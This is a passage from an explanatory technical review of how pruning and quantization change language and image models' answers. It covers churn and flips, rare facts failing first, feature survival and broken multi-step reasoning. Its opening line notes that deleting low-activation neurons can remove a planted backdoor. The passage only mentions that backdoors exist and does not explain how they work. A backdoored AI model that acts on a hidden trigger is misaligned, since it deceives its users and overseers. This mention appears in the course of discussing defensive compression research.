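Deleting neurons with low activation can remove a planted backdoor, but most people who prune a model want to know how pruning affects its answers to ordinary questions. To find out, researchers compare the original and compressed models' answers one by one.

### How weights are ranked

The simplest score for a weight is its magnitude, or absolute value. Engineers set the smallest weights to zero, assuming they contribute little.

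A small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large input. Wanda, a popular pruning method, therefore scores each weight as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$. The norm $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values that input $j$ takes over a sample of text. Suppose one output has a weight of 0.8 on an input with a norm of 1, and a weight of 0.3 on an input with a norm of 10. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3 weight first. Wanda gives the 0.8 weight a score of 0.8 and the 0.3 weight a score of 3, so it removes the 0.8 weight first.

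SparseGPT also uses sample text, but it adjusts the remaining weights as it goes to make up for the ones it has removed.

The effect of pruning depends heavily on the method. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) removed half the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model. Its perplexity rose by 30% with Wanda and more than a hundredfold with magnitude pruning.

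Wanda's score still combines an input's values across many tokens into one number. An input that equals 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest has the same norm as an input that equals 0.1 on every token. The sample can also be small. Wang and Bagci used 65,536 tokens, so an input that is active on only one token in a million would probably not be active in the sample.

Much of the evidence on changed answers comes from quantized models. Unlike pruning, quantization keeps all the weights but stores them at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which changes most of them slightly.

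### Photos that pruned classifiers label differently

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked whether pruned image classifiers with similar accuracy to unpruned ones also make similar predictions. Their largest test used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test photos. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each pruning level, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. At each level, they flagged a photo if the pruned networks' most common label for it differed from the unpruned networks' most common label.

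| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.1% | 144 | 2,193 |

Removing 70% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points but changed the usual label on 6% of the photos. Relative to the overall change in accuracy, some classes did better and others did worse, and the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

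The flagged photos were hard even for an unpruned network, which correctly labelled 40% of those flagged at 90% pruning, compared with 77% of all photos. So pruning can't have turned a right answer into a wrong one on most of the flagged photos. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 photos without telling them which were flagged. The flagged photos more often showed several objects (59%, compared with 40% of the others), required telling similar classes apart (44%, compared with 9%), and had a wrong or inadequate official label (20%, compared with 9%). Some changes may therefore have replaced one defensible label with another.

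The results for 16-bit weights suggest that many of the changes at light pruning are noise. Using 16-bit weights left accuracy almost unchanged, yet more photos were flagged than when 30% of the weights were removed. Hooker and colleagues trained separate networks for each kind of compression, so the 16-bit count probably reflects differences between training runs. The class results also suggest noise. At a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a change by chance, close to the 58 for 16-bit weights and the 68 for 30% pruning. The numbers at 70% and 90% pruning are much too high for chance to explain.

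Heavy pruning reduced accuracy more on unusual inputs. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 17 points (from 42% to 25%) on photos corrupted with impulse noise, compared with 4 points on the original photos.

### Flips in language models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted the answers that "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right when language models were compressed. Their flip rate is the same as churn. For example, 4-bit quantization flipped 6.1% of Llama 2 7B's answers on a test of everyday physical reasoning without changing its accuracy.

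One might expect pruning or quantization to break far more answers than it corrects. With four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer has only a one-in-three chance of making it right. Dutta and colleagues' results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU show why the flips nearly balance. For every 1,000 questions, the original model got about 632 right and 368 wrong. Quantizing it to 4 bits changed the results as follows:

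| Original answer | Questions | Changed | Of which now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 632 | 32 | 0 |
| Wrong | 368 | 49 | 24 |

Accuracy therefore fell by only eight questions in 1,000, although 56 had flipped. Wrong answers were more than twice as likely as right ones to change, because the model was less sure of them. On average, its first choice led its second by 43 percentage points when it was wrong and by 76 when it was right. About half of the wrong answers that changed became right, compared with the third expected by chance, presumably because the right answer was often a close second.

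The effect of flips on users is less clear. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies in open-ended conversations, the quantized Llama 2 70B scored 7.0 out of 10 and the original scored 7.4, but some smaller models scored higher after quantization. The researchers describe flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed.

Singh's audit found the same pattern in public test results. Across the 1,707 comparisons, the median churn was 12% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of about 5.4. Median churn was lower for newer compressed models than for those from 2023 (4.8% versus 13.7%), but the change in accuracy shrank by almost the same factor. Even among the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the median churn was 7.2%. In the most extreme of these, a model lost 34 right answers out of 198 and gained 34 others.

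The ratio of about five would probably differ on longer tests. If answers flip equally often in both directions, the observed change in accuracy tends towards zero as the number of questions grows, while churn stays about the same. With 12% churn, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 2.4 points for 200 questions and 0.8 points for 2,000.

### How far does this apply to pruning?

All 1,707 comparisons in Singh's audit involve quantized models, and Singh warns against extending the results to other kinds of compression. Dutta and colleagues also focus on quantization, but they tested pruning on fewer models and tasks. As they removed more of Llama 2 13B's weights with Wanda, the model's accuracy on MMLU barely changed while flips rose steadily. They also found many flips with SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns of weight matrices, even when it deleted very little.

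Both kinds of compression can be expected to flip some answers, because any small disturbance can swap two answers to which the model gives almost equal probability. In Hooker and colleagues' results, using 8-bit weights and removing half the weights had similar effects on accuracy and happened to produce the same number of flagged photos.

But churn in a quantized model is a poor guide to churn in a pruned one. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and chooses between named options. When they reduced the stored model to 600 MiB, the best rounding method changed 1.5% of its decisions, while the best way of deleting layers changed 11.9%. Rounding also did better than setting the smallest weights to zero.

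The original model's margins between its first and second choices predicted flip rates to within 1.1 percentage points for rounded models. For models with deleted layers or weights, the error was as large as 9 points. These results come from one type of small model and mostly synthetic questions, but they are a reason to measure flips directly on the pruned model.

### Rare answers fail first

Wang and Bagci tested which facts a language model loses first. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including Wanda, SparseGPT, a quantization method and several kinds of random damage. They used only questions that the intact model answered correctly, and measured how often the damaged versions still got each one right. They also counted how often each answer appeared in a public text collection of 2.6 trillion tokens.

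More frequent answers were more likely to survive pruning. For questions about capital cities, survival correlated with how often the country and capital appeared together, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.42 across the eight models. For science questions, the correlation with the answer's frequency was 0.38. As a control, the researchers asked the models to find a code given in the prompt, which requires no memory of the answer. The correlation on this task was only 0.08.

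The answer's frequency mattered more than the subject's. A frequently mentioned capital was more likely to survive even when the researchers controlled for how often the country appeared, but a frequently mentioned country was not more likely to survive when they controlled for the capital. This may explain why an earlier study found that compression spared knowledge about obscure subjects. According to Wang and Bagci, that study grouped facts by the subject's popularity and included facts that the intact model had never learned.

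When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named one more common than the right answer. A compressed model might therefore give a familiar answer when an unusual one is needed. Wang and Bagci mention uncommon medical diagnoses as a possible example but did not test any.

Frequency is only a rough guide, since correlations around 0.4 leave many exceptions. Many of the damaged models scored much lower than the originals, some below a tenth of the original score, so the results don't show how many rare facts a lightly pruned model would lose.

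Whether a fact survived random damage to the same model predicted its survival under pruning better than the frequency of the answer did. The correlation was 0.69 for Wanda and 0.71 for SparseGPT, compared with 0.36 and 0.37 for frequency. This suggests that some facts are fragile whichever weights are damaged. If each low-ranked weight stored a few particular facts, deleting those weights should destroy different facts from damaging weights at random.

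Whether a model loses an answer also depends on the form required. Damaged models lost the ability to write an answer before they lost the ability to choose it from a list, and they did worst when they had to write it twice in a fixed format. At moderate damage, 83% of the errors in that format were responses that broke its rules, and 79% of those responses still contained the right answer. A strict test would count all of these responses as lost answers.

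Compression may also be more likely to change a model's answers to questions unlike those it was trained on. In all 35 settings that Khan and Tiwari tested, it changed at least as large a share of decisions on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. Deleting six layers, for example, changed 9.1% of decisions on unfamiliar questions and 0.9% on familiar ones. But the original model was close to guessing on the unfamiliar questions, so its answers to them were probably easy to change.

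### Do rare features survive?

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report what looks like the opposite result. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of three small language models before and after pruning. A feature of the original model survived if it had a close match in the pruned model, meaning that each feature's direction was the other's nearest and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Rarely active features survived much more often than common ones:

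| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth of features | Most common fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 87% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 96% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91% | 23% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are easier to disrupt because they depend on weights that many features share. They conclude that pruning preserves specialised information.

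This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on rare answers. A feature can keep its direction but become active on the wrong inputs, or later layers can stop responding to it. A rare answer may also depend on common features, such as one indicating that the answer should be a city. If pruning disrupts that feature, the model can answer incorrectly even though a rare feature for the country remains.

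There is also reason to doubt that the pruned model still used the rare features. When the researchers trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting values, fewer than 4% of the features matched. Match rates between the original and pruned models were much higher, which suggests that their autoencoders shared starting values. A rarely active feature receives few updates during training, so it could stay close to its starting direction in both autoencoders and match whether or not the pruned model still used it. Comparing each feature with its starting direction would test this explanation.

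Borobia and colleagues tested whether surviving features matter more to the output. They ablated the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, one at a time, and found almost no difference. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the mean KL divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched.

But to ablate a feature, they replaced the model's activity with the autoencoder's copy, which missed 36% to 41% of the variance in the unpruned models. If they compared the result with the output of the untouched model, most of the measured change probably came from the copy's errors, which would be about the same whichever feature they ablated. In that case, we can learn little about either group from the test.

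The results on rare answers are therefore the better guide to what a pruned model will get wrong. Borobia and colleagues advise people who care about particular features, such as those relevant to safety, to check how often those features are active, because rare ones are more likely to survive pruning. Checking the pruned model's output on prompts where those features are active would be safer.

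### When deletion improves answers

Deleting low-ranked components can also correct a model's mistakes. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced LASER in *The Truth is in There*. LASER deletes the components with the smallest singular values from selected weight matrices. For each task, they searched for the matrix and the amount of deletion that worked best. The largest gains usually came from MLP matrices in later layers. On one set of factual questions, the accuracy of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J rose from about 13% to 24%. On questions that required combining several facts, its accuracy hardly changed.

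LASER improved GPT-J's answers to factual questions most when the facts appeared rarely in the model's training data. This can be consistent with the finding that rare answers fail first, because the two studies looked at different questions. Wang and Bagci followed facts that the intact model already got right, while LASER's gains came from questions the intact model had got wrong. LASER also changes only a few selected matrices, whereas ordinary pruning removes weights throughout the model. A model could therefore lose some rare facts under ordinary pruning and recover others under LASER.

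Sharma and colleagues also tested what the deleted pieces had contributed by keeping only those pieces in the matrix. The model then tended to produce common words, or a wrong answer of the right kind. The pieces had apparently been making these outputs more likely than the right answer, so deleting them allowed the model to answer correctly.

*How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation with experiments on small transformers and Pythia models. MLP layers tended to learn which words commonly follow others, and these associations could override an answer that depended on the prompt. The benefit of removing weights probably also depends on the task, as it did when Luan and colleagues adjusted singular values.

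### Are some flips just noise?

A model's answers can change even without compression. For example, running questions in different batches can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can slightly change the rounding. Khan and Tiwari measured this by rerunning their uncompressed model with different batch sizes and question orders. None of the 2,294 decisions changed, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.13% by the $3/n$ rule. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed 0.2% of decisions on familiar questions and 2.2% on unfamiliar ones.

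Their model makes each decision in one step. The noise could be greater for a language model that writes long answers, because early differences affect the rest of the answer.

For multiple-choice questions, Dutta and colleagues' results also suggest that noise from rerunning the test is small. Their gentlest quantization method flipped 0.26% of Llama 2 70B's answers on MMLU, compared with 5.65% for the 4-bit version. The 0.26% should already include any such noise, so noise can't explain most of the flips in the 4-bit model.

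Scoring can cause much larger differences. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's responses to maths problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. Researchers should check that they scored both models the same way before counting flips.

Chance also affects which compressed model a researcher gets. Singh compared two quantization methods that use sample text, and repeated the comparison with five different samples. In five of eight cases, the choice of sample changed which method was more accurate. Wanda and SparseGPT could have the same problem, since they also depend on sample text.

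If an answer changes every time the model is compressed, the change is a real effect of compression, even if the original model scored its top options almost equally. But we may learn little from it about what the deleted weights did, because many other small changes could have changed the same answer. Khan and Tiwari cite a study in which reordering the options changed 12% to 23% of similar models' answers.

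A researcher could find answers that depend more specifically on the deleted weights by pruning the model several times, each time with different sample text, and asking each question in several ways. The most convincing cases would be questions that the original model gets right in every wording and the pruned versions nearly always get wrong.

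## Does removing low-ranked weights or layers damage multi-step reasoning?

Pruning has many more chances to change the result when a model writes out its reasoning than when it makes a single choice among four options. The model may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the answer is right only if every step is right. If errors are independent and each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a right answer is $p^{30}$. This is 74% for $p = 0.99$ and 40% for $p = 0.97$, so pruning that lowers accuracy on single steps from 99% to 97% would lower accuracy on whole problems by 34 percentage points.

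Real errors are not independent, which can make the damage smaller or larger. The hypothetical models below make errors on 1% of steps before pruning and 3% after:

| Assumption | Right answers before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and nobody corrects them | 74% | 40% |
| Both models correct 80% of their errors | 94% | 83% |
| The original corrects 80%, the pruned model 40% | 94% | 58% |
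| All errors fall on a tenth of the problems | 90% | 90% |

The pruned model loses 11 points instead of 34 if it still corrects its errors well, and 36 if pruning also halves its rate of correction. In the last row, the original model already fails nearly all of the hard problems, so tripling its errors makes almost no difference.

### Ranking and removing layers

To delete a layer, an engineer passes that layer's input directly to the next layer. Removing a quarter of the layers makes a model about 1.3 times as fast, without special hardware.

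A common score for ranking layers, Block Influence, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output on sample text. Layers that barely change the direction of their input rank lowest. Like a ranking by variance, the score does not measure how sensitive later layers are to the change. A simpler method, reverse order, removes layers from the end of the model.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, then fine-tuned each pruned model on responses generated by the original. The table shows how much of the original's score each pruned model kept when they ranked layers by Block Influence. GSM8K tests school maths, HumanEval+ tests short programming tasks, and XSUM tests summarising news articles.

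| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 33% | 28% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 39% | 51% | 7% |

Multiple-choice scores hold up partly because guessing earns points. Random guessing would score about half as much as the original Llama and Qwen models do on multiple choice. Llama keeps about 80% of its above-chance score and Qwen about 60%, compared with 76% and 33% of their scores on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark. Adjusting for guessing therefore removes most of the gap between multiple choice and GSM8K for Llama, but not for Qwen.

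Removing layers can damage other abilities more than reasoning, depending on which layers are removed. When Shrestha and colleagues removed the last two layers of Llama and fine-tuned it, the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its summarization score. When they instead chose the two layers by Block Influence, it kept 93% and 98%, respectively.

Fine-tuning the pruned models specifically for GSM8K did not restore their original scores. The researchers trained all the remaining weights on the original models' solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral's reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The researchers describe this as a favourable setting, but Llama had reached 60.1% after fine-tuning on more general data, so 51.5% is not the most that training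 can recover.

Much more training may not be enough to recover multi-step reasoning after layers are removed. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a Llama model with half its layers removed and the rest trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the model differs from theirs in several ways and its developers reported stronger results after additional stages of training.

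### Mistakes within a single step

Accumulated errors cannot explain all of this damage, because pruned models also fail at simple arithmetic that takes only one token to answer. Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as "(7 + 5) - 6", and checked whether the right digit was the most likely next token. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama could lower its accuracy sharply. With a quarter of the layers gone, average accuracy across three models was 29%, compared with 10% for guessing. Fine-tuning recovered part of this loss, but it did not repair Minitron, which scored 13% compared with 58% for the original Llama.

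In a longer problem, these mistakes carry forward. One pruned model had to work out how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It set up the problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448 instead of 2,548.

Code is also vulnerable, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. One pruned model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, closing a square bracket with a round one. Removing layer 23 of Qwen made such errors much more common. Fine-tuned models with a quarter of their layers removed still left brackets unbalanced and used undefined variables.

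### Do small weights matter more for harder tasks?

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) raised an earlier version of this concern, about individual weights. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, they argued that small weights hold knowledge a model needs for difficult tasks. The title refers to parts of the genome that biologists once considered useless.

They defined difficulty in six ways. They made a single task harder by giving the model less training data, more answer options, a longer passage to search or fewer worked examples. Across tasks, they used the gap between human and model scores, and compared recalling a fact with choosing it from a list.

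Removing the smallest weights did more harm on harder tasks. The chat model Vicuna-7B could lose up to 14% of its weights without getting worse at MMLU when given five worked examples, but not when given none. Pruning with Wanda and SparseGPT showed the same pattern. Yin and colleagues also reported that further training could not undo the damage on difficult tasks.

The study measures damage as the fall in score divided by the original score, which partly produces this result by itself when difficulty is defined by the number of answer options. Suppose a model scores 70% with two options and 50% with four, and pruning reduces it to guessing. Its score falls by 29% with two options (to 50%) and by 50% with four (to 25%), even though it has lost all its ability in both cases. None of the six definitions of difficulty is based on the number of reasoning steps, so the study is only indirect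 evidence about long chains of reasoning.

More recent results on reasoning models fit the general pattern. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested smaller models that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter version on competition maths (AIME 2024), formal logic (FOLIO) and questions about the order of events:

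| Compression | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 23.3% | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 66.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 46.7% | 71.8% | 99.3% |

Someone who tested the model only on the order of events would conclude that half the weights were nearly irrelevant. Yin and colleagues thought that the damage from quantization did not increase steadily with task difficulty, as the damage from pruning did, but the 3-bit model also lost far more performance on the hardest test. The pattern may therefore depend less on removing small weights than on how much any compression disturbs the model.

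Researchers disagree about whether pruning harms reasoning or knowledge more. *UniComp* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score after pruning with Wanda. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues conclude that removing weights affects memorised knowledge more than reasoning. But in their 70-billion-parameter model, pruning halved the score on questions that require remembered facts, while it cut the score on the AIME maths test by almost two thirds and the score on the FOLIO logic test by only a tenth. The answer could therefore depend on which tests are used.

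### Longer reasoning and fewer right answers

Pruning can make a reasoning model slower, because the pruned model writes more. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, removed half the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model with SparseGPT, using three kinds of sample text. They then timed it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

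| Sample text for pruning | Accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 93.6% | 23 minutes |
| Web pages | 74.4% | 135 minutes |
| Maths problems | 81.2% | 116 minutes |
| Maths problems with the model's own reasoning | 90.0% | 35 minutes |

Removing half the weights seemed to do little harm when the model was tested on web pages, but it considerably damaged the model's reasoning. SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from removing different weights.

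Wanda makes no such adjustment, so it is a better test of the ranking itself. *OBC-Prune* (2026) reports results for Wanda on a similar model with 40% of the weights removed. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 88.6% before pruning. After pruning, it was 70.2% with web pages as the sample, 86.2% with the paper's own selection of text, and 63.4% with the sample from Lucas and colleagues. The choice of text therefore affects which weights are safe to remove, but using the model's own reasoning doesn't always help.

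A pruned model can write longer reasoning and still answer correctly. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that pruning raised the average length of a model's reasoning on GSM8K from 386 to 799 tokens, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. Nearly all the extra length came from responses that finished normally. On harder AIME problems, length rose by 25% and accuracy fell by 14 points.

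### Wrong, unfinished or just different?

For the egg problem, the original model might calculate 32 × 6 = 192 eggs a day and then 192 × 7 = 1,344 a week. A pruned model could differ from it in three ways:

- It could give a wrong answer, such as 2,448.
- It could get the same answer by different steps, for instance by calculating 6 × 7 = 42 eggs per chicken and then 42 × 32 = 1,344.
- Its text could degrade, for instance by reaching 1,344 and then checking it over and over, perhaps without ever giving a final answer.

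An accuracy score counts a wrong answer and an unfinished one as the same failure, and can't detect different steps at all. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, separated wrong answers from unfinished ones. They started with responses that the original model had got right and looked at what happened on the same problems after pruning with SparseGPT. The table shows a seven-billion-parameter model with a limit of 16,384 tokens:

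| Test | Weights removed | Still right | Unfinished | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, harder problems | 50% | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| MATH-500, harder problems | 60% | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| AIME 2025 | 50% | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| AIME 2025 | 60% | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Programming | 50% | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| Programming | 60% | 25% | 48% | 27% |

On MATH-500, nearly all the additional failures at 60% were unfinished responses. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' claim that much of the damage is a failure to stop. But wrong answers were just as common as unfinished ones on AIME, and more common on programming at 50%. Some of the losses would also occur without pruning, because these models choose tokens partly at random and don't solve the same problems every time.

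With 60% of the weights removed, 41% of the unfinished responses on MATH-500 had already stated the right answer, typically after about 2,100 tokens. On AIME, raising the token limit to 65,536 allowed only 10 of 68 unfinished responses to finish, and none of the 10 was right.

Forcing a pruned model to stop and answer recovers little of the lost accuracy, which suggests that failure to stop isn't the main problem. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 before pruning and 67.6% with 60% of its weights removed. Stopping it after 8,192 tokens and asking for an answer raised this to 70.8%. Nguyen and colleagues also found a direction in the model's activity that separated responses that finished from those that looped. Pushing the activity along this direction raised accuracy to 72.5%, but most of the loss remained.

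Ordinary loss could miss a pruned model's failure to stop reasoning. Given the original model's reasoning, the seven-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed assigned an average probability of over 92% to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the original had stopped. Yet it often fails to reach a good stopping point when it generates its own reasoning. With 70% of the weights removed, the probability on the original model's reasoning fell to about 4%.

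Loops also show that errors can be far from independent, since a pruned model is much more likely to repeat itself if it has just done so. Nguyen and colleagues counted a paragraph as a repeat if it shared much of its wording with an earlier one. On AIME, pruning a seven-billion-parameter model by 60% raised the chance of a repeat from 2.6% to 6.4% immediately after a new paragraph, and from 2.9% to 33% immediately after another repeat.

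Removing layers can turn a model's checking, which should limit accumulated errors, into a loop. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe a model with one layer removed that found a correct candidate answer, then kept writing "But wait" and rechecking the same cases until it rejected the answer. They also tested models with layers removed on reasoning budgets of 512 to 8,192 tokens. Extra tokens still helped Qwen3-8B in most of these tests when one layer was removed, but no longer helped much when two or three were. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples improved the models with two or three missing layers, but they remained far behind the original.

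A pruned model can lose ability without producing degraded text, and vice versa. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen and Llama, maths and coding scores sometimes collapsed while the text remained largely free of repetition. When they removed layer 24 of Mistral, the model gave valid answers but then rambled, so repetition rose sharply without a matching drop in scores.

It is harder to tell whether a pruned model reached the same answer by different steps. Its responses on GSM8K doubled in length, but the extra tokens could be new steps, more checking or repetition. A researcher would need to compare intermediate results on problems that both models got right, such as whether both calculated 192 eggs a day. Matching steps would still not prove that the models computed them the same way internally, because pruning changed how some circuits worked.

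Starting a pruned model partway through a correct solution can separate a failure at one stage from errors made earlier. Nguyen and colleagues did this on MATH-500 by giving the pruned seven-billion-parameter model the original model's reasoning up to just after it had reached the right answer, so the pruned model only had to finish. It failed to finish within the limit in 2% of 2,560 attempts with half its weights removed, 15% with 60% removed and 65% with 70% removed.
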